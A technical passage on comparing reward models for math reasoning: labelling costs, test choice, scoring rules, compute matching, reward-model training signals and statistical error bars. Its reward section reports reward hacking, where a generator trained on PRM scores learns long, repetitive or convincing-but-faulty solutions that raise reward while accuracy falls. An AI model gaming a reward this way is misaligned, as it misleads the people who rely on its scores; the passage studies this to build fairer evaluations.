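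Lee and colleagues' method generated only 2% as many tokens as Monte Carlo labelling but took 16% as long, because reading text also takes computation. The choice of unit reverses one of their comparisons. An existing method that adds completions from a second model reached an F1 of 36.6, taking 1.17 times as long as Monte Carlo labelling and generating 2.38 times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing quality by the resources used. By that measure, the existing method is about 1.1 times as efficient as Monte Carlo labelling if the resource is time, but only about 0.6 times as efficient if it is tokens.

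Dividing quality by cost also favors cheap labels too much. Random labels cost almost nothing, so they would look extremely efficient even though a PRM trained on them would be useless. Plotting quality against cost avoids this problem.

Published compute figures are often a competitor's estimates. Duan and colleagues trained a PRM on uncertain solutions from a pool of more than a million and reached an F1 of 75.0, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM. They report generating only 6% as many tokens for labelling as the Qwen team, whose total they estimate at more than 17 billion. Because the Qwen team had not released its data, Duan and colleagues based this estimate on statistics from their own dataset. They also counted all tokens equally, although the Qwen pipeline used models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger model takes roughly ten times as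 much computation per token.

### What 23,000 training examples leave out

The 7-billion-parameter generative verifier in *GenPRM*, which checks steps with rationales and code, reached a first-error F1 of 75.2 with one verification per solution. The paper emphasises that the verifier was trained on only 23,000 examples, all from MATH, while its comparison table lists hundreds of thousands for several rivals. The 23,000 figure is correct, but it includes only the examples left at the end of a long pipeline.

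The developers started with the 7,500 MATH training problems and sampled up to 2,048 solutions to each, to get both correct and incorrect ones. They ran 32 to 128 completions from every step, with the most for problems the completer seldom solved. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the rationales and programs, and the developers ran the programs and gave the model the results. Finally, consensus filtering with a judge removed about 51% of the candidates, so there must have been about 47,000 before filtering.

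The relative size of two datasets can depend heavily on whether we count training examples or completions. As a rough estimate, assume eight steps per solution in both datasets. With 64 completions per step, the 47,000 candidates for the *GenPRM* dataset need about 24 million completions. The dataset from Wang and colleagues has 445,000 solutions and would need about 28 million at eight completions per step. The *GenPRM* dataset has about one-nineteenth as many training examples but needs nearly as many completions. The estimate leaves out generating the rationales, running the judge and sampling most of the solutions.

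Each example also contains far more supervision than an ordinary one. A standard PRM learns one label per step, whereas this verifier also learns from an explanation and a program written by a model that scores 83.7 on ProcessBench. In the paper's control, a model trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer only Yes or No for each step scored 60.0, well below the 73.5 that the Qwen team's PRM reached. The verifier's extra 15.2 points over the control therefore depend on the explanations and programs it was trained on, and on the additional computation it uses to write its own at test time.

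The backbones also differ. The verifier starts from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, while the Qwen team's PRM starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. To find out how much the data contributed, a researcher could train an ordinary PRM and the generative verifier from the same backbone, on growing subsets of the 47,000 candidates, and plot the performance of both against the full cost of producing each subset.

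The 23,000 figure is still useful to a team that downloads the released dataset, because the labels already exist and only the fine-tuning remains. A team building the same kind of verifier for chemistry or law would have to run the whole pipeline, and would first need problems with answers that a script can check.

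## Choosing tests and scoring rules

Even if two evaluators match in data, backbone and cost, the choice of test can decide which one wins. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM with 72 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K. When each picked one of eight solutions, the ORM reached 68.9% accuracy and the PRM 64.9%. On ProcessBench, the ORM had a first-error F1 of 38.9 and the PRM 56.5. The difference in size can't explain this reversal, because both tests compared the same two models.

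### What each test gives credit for

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose none of the eight candidates for the bakery problem is sound, but one is the lucky solution that ends in 25. An evaluator that judges every step correctly gives all eight a low score, so its choice is close to arbitrary. One that misses the faulty steps but recognises a plausible final answer picks the lucky solution and gets full credit. The test therefore favours evaluators trained on final-answer labels or Monte Carlo labels, since both also count reaching 25 as success.

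This bias grows with problem difficulty. The Qwen team sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and checked by hand a random selection of those with correct answers. Faulty steps were more common on harder problems, the same trend experts found in ProcessBench. A strict evaluator that rejects lucky solutions can still earn credit by choosing a sound one from the same pool. It loses credit when the pool contains no sound solution, which is much more likely on Olympiad problems.

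Most PRMs are far from strict. ProcessBench contains 521 lucky solutions, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the faulty step in them. Their average gives the benchmark's four parts equal weight, although the GSM8K part has only seven such solutions. In the last column below, all 521 solutions have equal weight.

| PRM | Average of the four parts | All 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|
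| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4% | 21.5% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14.0% |

Apart from the Qwen team's own two final models, every PRM in the test had an average detection rate below 50%. Even these rates can overstate the ability of an evaluator that flags nearly everything, so they are informative only alongside the pass rate on sound solutions. EurusPRM-Stage2, an implicit PRM, passed between 18% and 44% of sound solutions, depending on the part of the benchmark, so it probably detected some errors only because it flags so many solutions.

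The Qwen team also found that four of the released PRMs each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that optimising for best-of-N makes PRMs behave like ORMs. That may be right, but Monte Carlo labels could produce the same pattern without that optimisation. A value model's predictions become more certain as the solution nears its end, so its lowest score for a failing solution tends to come late. Whatever the cause, a best-of-N result for such a PRM is weak evidence of how well it checks the earlier steps.

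First-error tests favour models trained on step labels, because they score a model on finding the first wrong step. A PRM's training labels include that step's position, unlike an ORM's. These tests also penalise value models, since a low score for a sound step in a very hard problem counts as a false alarm even if the model is right that the solution will probably fail. An evaluator that correctly rejects a solution but marks the wrong step as the first error gets no credit.

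A fairer way to compare the two kinds of label is to ask each evaluator whether the whole solution is sound, and to grade the verdict against expert step marks. Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning then count as flawed, and an ORM can compete without having to locate the mistake. The three results together show whether a PRM's advantage lies in picking right answers, recognising bad reasoning or finding the mistake. How much each result matters depends on the use. Faulty reasoning behind a right answer may be acceptable in a service that returns only a number, but not in one that shows worked solutions to students.

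### Turning step scores into a solution score

In best-of-N selection, a process reward model (PRM) needs a rule for combining its step scores into one score per solution, and the choice of rule can change which solution is selected. For example, if solution A scores 0.9 on all four steps and solution B scores 0.7, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, ranking by the lowest step score selects A, while ranking by the final step score selects B.

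| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.656 | 0.632 | A |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.98 | B |

The best way to combine step scores depends on what they estimate. The product suits scores that give the probability that each step is correct if the earlier steps are. B's first step then has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the later scores don't reduce that chance. The minimum is cruder because it uses only the weakest step's score, and the last score alone would ignore the possible error in the first step.

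If the scores forecast whether the final answer will be correct, as they do when a model is trained on Monte Carlo labels, B's low first score means only that the outcome was uncertain at that point. By the last step, the forecast has risen to 98%. This forecast is already based on all the earlier steps, so multiplying the forecasts would count the same uncertainty several times.

The last step's score is also the natural choice for a PRM trained to predict whether all the steps *so far* are correct, the definition that Uesato and colleagues used. Suppose the first of four steps has a 0.7 probability of being correct and the rest are certainly right. The PRM's score would be 0.7 at every step. The last score is then the correct probability for the whole solution, while the product of the scores is 0.24. The choice of scoring rule therefore depends on how the labels are worded as well as on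 their source.

Zhang and colleagues tried all three rules on several PRMs. These are the average accuracies over seven benchmarks, with eight candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

| PRM | Labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | Human | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |
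| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge, filtered | 67.6% | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.2% | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 64.2% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 64.9% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The top two rows share a backbone, and their order depends on the scoring rule. Human labels lead by 0.6 points with the product and 0.7 with the minimum, but Monte Carlo labels lead by 0.7 with the last step. A paper that reported only one of these columns could therefore favor either type of label. With the best rule for each PRM, the difference shrinks to 0.2 points.

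These two rows and the Qwen team's final PRM fit the theory. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last step for Monte Carlo labels and the product or minimum for human and judge labels. The bottom three rows fit less well, since all three PRMs use Monte Carlo labels but do worst or second worst with the last step. Much of the last step's poor performance comes from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU STEM. Without it, the last step is slightly ahead for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, though still behind for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B. The theory is a good guide to which rules to try, but it doesn't reliably predict which will perform best.

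A paper can also follow a recommendation that doesn't apply to its labels. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), a language model judges whether each step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. For correctness labels like these, the Qwen team recommends using the product or minimum of the step scores. *SPARE* uses the last step's score instead and cites the Qwen paper in support. This rule may suit its PRM best, since Rizvi and colleagues report that it gives better results, but their labels don't meet the condition under which the Qwen team recommended it.

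The safest procedure is to try all three rules on held-out problems and fix the best one for each evaluator before running the test. The evaluators can use different rules, since using the product for both would handicap one trained on forecasts, but they need the same number of rules to choose from. Reporting the test scores under every rule also lets readers see whether the result depends on the choice.

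Some tasks call for a fourth rule, the average of the step scores. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied systems that analyse data by writing and running code. Such a system may guess a column name, get an error message and then use the right name. General PRMs give the failed guess a very low score, so the product or minimum gives the whole solution a very low score even when it ends correctly. An average would lower the solution's score less. Qiu and colleagues also trained their own PRM to give 0.5 for mistakes that the system can correct and 0 for those that it can't.

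A judge model needs a scoring rule too. QwQ-32B-Preview reached a best-of-8 accuracy of 65.3% when it marked the steps of each solution and the researchers chose the solution with the largest share of correct steps. It reached 67.6% in a knockout tournament, where it compared solutions in pairs. This 2.3-point gain required no training and is larger than most of the gaps between sources of labels.

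### Thresholds and step boundaries

The threshold in a first-error test also has to suit what the scores estimate. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense for the probability that a step is correct, but not for a value model's forecasts. Each evaluator should therefore have its own threshold, chosen on held-out solutions that experts have marked.

Best-of-N results are less sensitive to the scale of the scores than first-error results are. If an adjustment raises all scores but preserves their order, the minimum and last-step rules still pick the same solution, although the product rule may not. An evaluator with badly scaled scores can therefore do well in selection but poorly in a first-error test until someone adjusts the threshold.

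A threshold also has to work across problems, while best-of-N only compares solutions to the same problem. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues at ShanghaiTech University, 2026) tests this separately by pooling the solutions to all the problems, ranking them by score, and measuring how consistently correct solutions rank above incorrect ones. An evaluator that does well on this test can use one threshold for both easy and hard problems.

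Step boundaries especially affect the product of the step scores. If every step scores 0.95, a solution has a product of 0.77 when it is split into five steps and 0.60 when the same text is split into ten. The product therefore penalises candidates for having more line breaks. The test solutions should follow the step format that the PRM saw in training, and if two PRMs were trained on different formats, each should get its own version of the same text. Expert marks must be assigned to the matching steps in each version. If the faulty division in the bakery solution is in step 3 of one version and step 5 of another, both count as the same error.

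### Making an ORM score steps

Researchers need a score for each step to include an ORM in a first-error test. An ORM trained token by token already produces these scores. For other ORMs, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba cut each solution after every step and scored each partial solution as if it were complete.

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B got a first-error F1 of 38.9 this way, higher than several released PRMs. The Qwen team takes this as evidence that the ORM can recognise faulty steps. But the ORM passed only 46.1% of error-free GSM8K solutions, less than half the share passed by the PRM trained on PRM800K. This may be because an ORM trained on complete solutions treats an unfinished one as faulty for lacking an answer. The low F1 would then partly reflect how the researchers used the ORM.

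A researcher could check this by looking only at sound solutions. If the ORM gives low scores to most beginnings but a high score to the finished text, the low scores come from cutting the solutions short. Scoring the change between one partial solution and the next, or choosing a separate threshold for each relative position in the solution, might then give a fairer result. An ORM that still can't find errors may be good at choosing solutions, so its failure here shouldn't decide a comparison of selectors.

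### The candidates and the baseline

Whether an evaluator helps can depend on which model generates the test solutions. With eight candidates from a 7-billion-parameter generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority voting by 1.4 points, 67.6% to 66.2%. With candidates from the 72-billion-parameter version of the same generator, it trailed majority voting, 69.9% to 70.2%. The generator also affects how training labels compare. With the larger generator, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels from Wang and colleagues beat the one trained on PRM800K under all three aggregation rules, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Testing on solutions from at least two generators, one of them stronger than the model that wrote the training solutions, would reveal such changes.

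The number of candidates matters too, as Zhang and colleagues at ShanghaiTech showed with a conditional reward model (CRM). For each step, it estimates the probability $h_t$ that this step ruins a solution that was sound until then. The score of a solution is the probability that no step does so:

$$S=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

One part of the loss uses only the final-answer label. Another uses the location of the first error, from the Monte Carlo labels of Wang and colleagues. The ShanghaiTech team trained several versions, each with a different share of these locations, and tested them on 500 MATH problems:

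| Share of error locations used | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

As the pool grew from eight to 128 candidates, accuracy fell by 8.8 points without error locations and rose by 3.6 with all of them. The locations therefore appear to add 6.0 points at eight candidates and 18.4 at 128. Anyone who tested only with eight would also conclude that half the locations work better than all of them. The experiment is well controlled, since the solutions, the backbone and the rest of the loss stay the same. However, it tests only one kind of model, and an ordinary ORM on the same data did much better than the version without locations.

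Small benchmarks can make the effect of the number of candidates, N, look larger than it is. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM led their ORM by 0.4 points with eight candidates but trailed it by 1.3 points with 64. The two tests used different benchmarks, and the 64-candidate test included AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The ORM solved 11 of them and the PRM solved 7. Without AIME 2024, the PRM would lead the 64-candidate test by about one point.

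Majority voting needs only the sampled answers, so every best-of-N table should include it. On 500 MATH problems with 20 candidates each, Rizvi and colleagues found that voting reached 23.4%, while selecting the highest-scored candidate reached 20.2% with their ORM and 20.9% with their PRM. Without the voting baseline, readers would see that the PRM beat the ORM but not that both did worse than voting. Weighting the votes by the evaluators' scores did improve on plain voting, reaching 23.8% with the ORM and 24.1% with the PRM. With 256 candidates, weighted voting reached 31.2% with the ORM and 32.4% with the PRM, against 30.5% for plain voting.

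Majority voting is just as hard to beat outside mathematics. Qiu and colleagues tested six released PRMs on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, using solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model. When the pool grew from 8 to 16 solutions, majority voting improved from 37.1% to 38.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 31.3% to 29.1%, and the three other discriminative PRMs also got worse. The two generative PRMs improved, but only to about 34%. Qiu and colleagues' own PRM, which was trained for this kind of task and can run code, rose from 39.8% to 40.9%.

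The result may change again if the evaluator guides a search. With one 3-billion-parameter backbone, the ShanghaiTech team's PRM beat their ORM by 5.4 points when selecting from 128 finished solutions to MATH problems. The beam search tests used other models and up to 100 samples. In the two tests with Qwen generators, the ORM scored 58.1% and 60.7%, compared with 58.0% and 60.1% for the PRM. With a Llama model, the PRM was ahead by 2.9 points. These figures suggest that a PRM's advantage in selection may not carry over to search, even though search uses the scores of individual steps.

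### Matching the cost of running the evaluators

Giving two evaluators the same candidates doesn't give them the same computation. A discriminative evaluator reads each solution once, while a generative verifier writes a check, perhaps many times. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the methods at a fixed total cost. If the generator writes $S$ solutions and a verifier of the same size writes $V$ checks of each, the cost in units of one solution is

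$$C(S,V)=S\,(1+\lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifiers wrote up to 2,048 tokens per check, and solutions had up to 1,024, so $\lambda$ is 2.

The following table shows how many solutions a team could generate with a compute budget of 64 units. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so the table adds one unit per solution for a discriminative evaluator the same size as the generator. It leaves out the compute the generative verifier uses for reading.

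| Method | Cost per solution | Solutions for a budget of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | 64 |
| Discriminative evaluator | 2 | 32 |
| Generative verifier, 1 check | 3 | 21 |
| Generative verifier, 8 checks | 17 | 3 |
| Generative verifier, 32 checks | 65 | 0 |

Singhi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a fine-tuned version of the same model to check them. When they counted only solutions, the verifier with 32 checks per solution looked very efficient, because it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. When they also counted the checks, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

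The verifier is still useful to a team with enough computation to generate more than about 128 solutions, the point at which voting stopped improving. It also helped most on hard problems, with relative improvements of up to 30%. As the budget grows, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks, with a scaling exponent 1.5 to 2 times as large. A comparison at one arbitrary split, such as 32 checks for every solution, may therefore understate how well a generative verifier can perform for the computation it uses.

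The size of a token-matched baseline depends on whether read tokens count as well as written ones. The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) either certifies an answer or declines to give one. It writes an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and reads 71,628, while a single solution takes 5,284 written tokens and 795 read. The matching baseline is therefore a vote over 8 solutions if only written tokens count, or over 19 if read tokens count too. In the comparison with the 8-solution baseline, which answered only when all eight solutions agreed, 87.6% of the verifier's accepted answers were right, compared with 82.9% of the baseline's. The baseline accepted only 35 answers, so the gap corresponds to fewer than two of them.

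Counting tokens also ignores the size of the models. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates the number of operations as

$$\hat C = 2\,(T_{\text{gen}}+T_{\text{prompt}})\sum_m P_m,$$

where $T_{\text{gen}}$ and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ are the lengths of the generated text and the prompt, and the sum adds the parameters of the generator and of every verifier. The method uses two PRMs based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The paper counts them as 8 billion parameters together, on the assumption that they share all but their last four layers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the total is 9.5 billion. The implementation that the researchers ran kept the PRMs separate, which would make it 15.5 billion. An estimate for a more efficient version is useful to readers who might build it, but a matched comparison should use the version that produced the accuracy.

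Two evaluators that use the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time. A discriminative evaluator reads all the tokens of a solution at once, while a generative verifier writes its check one token after another. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) therefore compares the two kinds at equal total operations and at equal total time, counting the writing of the candidates in both. Time also depends on engineering. Qiu and colleagues cut the time for their PRM's checks from 24.7 to 3.3 seconds per sample by running them in parallel, with no change in the 21,456 tokens used. GenPRM took 14.9 seconds and 7,061 tokens. The parallel version is faster only because GenPRM wasn't parallelized in the same way.

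A verifier can save computation if its scores determine when to stop sampling. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the verifier scores two candidates, and the generator writes more only if both score low. This method reached 77% accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition with solutions from Qwen3-32B, using 75% as many tokens as majority voting. The verifier has 8 billion parameters and the generator 32 billion, so the saving in operations is probably larger than the saving in tokens. A fairer baseline would be majority voting that also stops early, for example once the first few answers agree, because early stopping is the method's main advantage.

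Plotting accuracy against total compute avoids most of these difficulties, provided the split between generating solutions and checking them is chosen on held-out problems at each compute budget. Readers can then find the accuracy at their own budget.

### Using the evaluator as a reward

The hardest test of an evaluator is to train a generator on its scores. In best-of-N selection, the evaluator's mistakes matter only if they occur on the N samples. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce whatever scores well, so the generator can learn to exploit mistakes that ordinary samples would almost never trigger. Researchers call this reward hacking, and its usual sign is that reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

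The ShanghaiTech team observed it when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without final-answer checks in the reward. The reward scores came from an ordinary PRM, the ranking method PQM, or the team's own CRM. A separate run used only final-answer checks. The selection results below come from the same three types of evaluator, built on a 3-billion-parameter backbone.

| Source of the scores | Best of 128, MATH | After training, MATH | After training, AIME 2024 |
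|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 54.6% | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| PQM | 55.8% | 72.0% | 13.3% |
| CRM | 56.6% | 77.8% | 43.3% |
| Final-answer check | | 76.2% | 30.0% |

The three evaluators are within two points of each other when used for selection, but differ by more than six points on MATH when used as rewards. With the PRM and PQM as rewards, the generator learned to write long, repetitive solutions that earned high scores, while its accuracy dropped. The reward test doesn't include the ORM, so it compares ways of using step labels and can't show whether step labels are better than outcome labels.

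How scores are added up may explain part of the difference. If the reward is a sum of positive step scores, five steps at 0.9 earn 4.5, and repeating the last step ten times raises the total to 13.5. CRM's reward for a step is $\log(1-h_t)$, which is never positive, so an extra step can't increase the total. An ordinary PRM with a reward of the same form might do much better, and would be a useful control.

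Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) show how much the form of the reward matters in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a final-answer check plus scores from a fixed 7-billion-parameter PRM. Wrong solutions can earn high PRM scores. In one example, the generator had to maximise an expression in four variables, assumed without justification that they were all equal, and got 3/4 instead of the correct value of about 0.81. The PRM gave its tidy reasoning a score of 0.736. They correct for this by centring, which subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem. That average was 0.643 here, so this solution gets a bonus of only 0.093.

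| Reward, with number of solutions per problem | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Final-answer check, 8 | 68.4% |
| Final-answer check, 16 | 69.7% |
| Check and PRM, without centring, 8 | 67.8% |
| Check and PRM, with centring, 8 | 74.9% |

The figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of at most one point. The same PRM looks slightly harmful or very helpful depending on whether one subtraction is applied. With four solutions per problem, centring gave 74.1%, while four other ways of adding the PRM's scores to the reward gave between 60.9% and 65.7%. Comparing two evaluators requires using the same reward design for both, and ideally testing more than one design, because a single design may suit only one of them.

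Rezaei Ravari and colleagues emphasise that their method needs fewer solutions per problem, but acknowledge that this leaves out the computation needed to run the PRM. As a rough estimate, writing or reading a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six more. For each token, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator needs 12 billion operations and the PRM another 14 billion. By this estimate, training with 8 solutions and the PRM takes about 8% more computation than training with 16 solutions and no PRM, although the accuracy gain remains.

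Qiu and colleagues also combined the two signals. Half of their reward came from the final answer and half from the average of the step scores, so padding a solution with repeated steps wouldn't raise the reward. They replaced the PRM's score for the last step with the outcome when the two disagreed. The resulting data-analysis system reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, and beat one trained on outcomes alone. As in the experiments by Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, the final-answer check limits how far the generator can exploit the PRM, so these results don't show that the PRM would be safe as the only reward.

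A fair version of this test starts every run from the same generator, with the same problems, reward design and number of updates, and repeats each run with several seeds. It includes a run rewarded only by final-answer checks, and it measures accuracy without using either evaluator. The researchers should plot reward and accuracy throughout training, since a run that stops early may end before the generator learns to exploit a weakness in the evaluator. They should also have people read a sample of the highest-scoring solutions near the end of training, because the generator may learn to write convincing but faulty reasoning that still reaches the right answers, and measuring accuracy wouldn't detect this.

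## Measuring uncertainty and auditing a published comparison

Many of the comparisons described so far give one score per evaluator without showing how much it would change if someone repeated the experiment. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the average of endless repeats. Published standard errors may understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that they are 40% to 60% too small in typical language-model evaluations.

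### Three sources of variation

A repeat of the comparison could use different test problems, and the generator could write different solutions to them. Training the evaluator with a new random seed, which controls things such as the order of the training examples, could also change the evaluator slightly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, since a team wants to know how a model will do on new problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from this choice data noise, and the variation between a model's answers to one question prediction noise. (This is not the Wang of *Math-Shepherd*.)

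To compare evaluators A and B, a researcher records a difference for each problem: 1 if only A picks a correct solution, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are $M$ problems, $K$ separate pools of candidates per problem and $S$ training runs of each evaluator. The variance of the average difference is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac{\omega^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2}{MK}+\frac{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}{S},$$

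and the standard error is its square root. The first two terms follow Miller's analysis, and the third extends it to training.

| Source of variation | Symbol | How to estimate it | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | $\omega^2$ | Average the $K$ differences for each problem, take the variance of these averages, and subtract $\sigma^2/K$ | More problems |
| Sampled solutions | $\sigma^2$ | Take the variance of the differences between pools for the same problem, and average it over problems | More pools or more problems |
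| Training seed | $\tau_A^2,\ \tau_B^2$ | Retrain each evaluator with new seeds and take the variance of its accuracy | More training runs |

Repeating a test on the same problems can't measure the first kind of variation, which comes from the choice of problems. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models gave the same answers every time, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

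The formula assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, has 2,500 questions but only 250 different problems, each in several languages. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 when treating all versions of a problem as one cluster.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models outside mathematics, trained with the same base model, inputs and sample weights. The first was trained on whether a response states all the grounds for its decision, and the second on whether the decision is correct. Among responses with correct decisions, the first ranked complete justifications above incomplete ones 69.2% of the time, and the second did so 58.9% of the time. Some of the benchmark's 904 prompts are versions of the same case, so the standard error of this gap should be clustered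 by case.

### Estimating best-of-N accuracy from a larger pool

Drawing many separate pools takes a lot of computation. It takes less computation to sample one large pool of $n$ solutions per problem and average the evaluator's result over every subset of $N$ solutions. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an estimator of this kind, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it to avoid wastefully drawing fresh samples for every value of $N$.

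First, rank the solutions from the highest score to the lowest. The evaluator picks the solution at rank $j$ when the subset contains it and none of the solutions above it. With $e_j$ equal to 1 if that solution is correct and 0 otherwise, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives the accuracy for one problem as

$$\text{best-of-}N=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{N}}\left[\binom{n-1}{N-1}e_1+\binom{n-2}{N-1}e_2+\dots+\binom{N-1}{N-1}e_{n-N+1}\right].$$

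If several solutions have the same score, each gets the average $e$ of the tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

Suppose an evaluator ranks four solutions to the bakery problem, and their answers from top to bottom are 31, 25, 25 and 35, where 25 is correct. Of the six possible pairs, the top solution is chosen from three, the second from two and the third from one, so best-of-2 accuracy is 3/6, or 50%. Best-of-3 accuracy is 25% and best-of-4 accuracy is 0, because a larger subset is more likely to include the top-ranked solution, which is wrong.

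The subsets overlap, so they aren't independent observations. Each problem gives one accuracy for A and one for B, and the standard error comes from how the difference between them varies across problems. The method needs $n$ to be well above $N$, since a pool of exactly $N$ solutions has only one subset of size $N$.

Lowering the generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to reduce this variation would change which candidates the evaluators see. Miller also gives an example in which lowering it triples the part of the variance that more sampling can't remove.

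The chosen solutions are sometimes graded by a noisy judge model instead of a script. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that grading the winner with the same scores that selected it can overstate its quality. If two solutions are equally good, the one that happens to score higher wins, and its score is too high on average. When the judge scores every candidate $K$ times, those scores can give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality only if the selection uses fewer than $K$ scores per candidate. The researcher can therefore hold back one score per candidate for grading, or have the judge score the winner again.

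### A paired test on 500 problems

Suppose evaluators A and B each choose from the same candidates on 500 problems, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 335 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 100 |

A's accuracy is 75% and B's is 72%. The 435 problems on which they agree don't favour either one. If $b$ is the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, the difference and its standard error are

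$$\bar d=\frac{b-c}{M}=\frac{15}{500}=3.0\text{ points},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{M}}=\frac{\sqrt{64.55}}{500}\approx1.6\text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly −0.1 to 6.1 points. It barely includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. A fair coin tossed 65 times would give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 about 8% of the time.

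A researcher who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{500}+\frac{0.72\times0.28}{500}}\approx2.8\text{ points}.$$

This interval runs from about −2.5 to 8.5. The paired interval is narrower because both evaluators tend to succeed on the same problems. Their results have a correlation of 0.67, so much of the random variation from the choice of problems cancels out. Using the same candidates for both also narrows the interval, because neither evaluator can succeed on a problem for which the generator wrote no correct solution.

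Most papers don't publish results for each problem, but Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. The paired variance on many tests is about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models. By this rule, the 5.8-point lead of the PRM from Lightman and colleagues on 500 problems is about three standard errors, while the 0.9-point lead that *Math-Shepherd* reported on 500 MATH problems is less than half of one. The rule comes from models that write their own answers, so it may overstate the error for two evaluators that score the same candidate answers.

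Miller also explains how to choose the size of a test in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

$$M=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

problems, where $v$ is the variance of the differences on single problems. In the example $v$ is 0.129, so reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100 problems. With 500, the smallest difference the test would usually detect is 4.5 points.

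Averaging over several pools can reduce the standard error. On a set of 500 MATH problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. If the ratio in the example were exactly one half, averaging over ten pools per problem would cut the total standard error from 1.6 to about 0.9 points.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two evaluators are equally good. To claim a tie, a researcher should decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, say 1 point either way, and check that the whole interval lies within those limits. The interval from −0.1 to 6.1 supports neither a tie nor a win for A.

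First-error F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it needs another method, and a bootstrap works well. The researcher redraws the flawed and the sound solutions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the two evaluators' F1 scores each time. The spread of these differences over a few thousand repetitions gives the interval.

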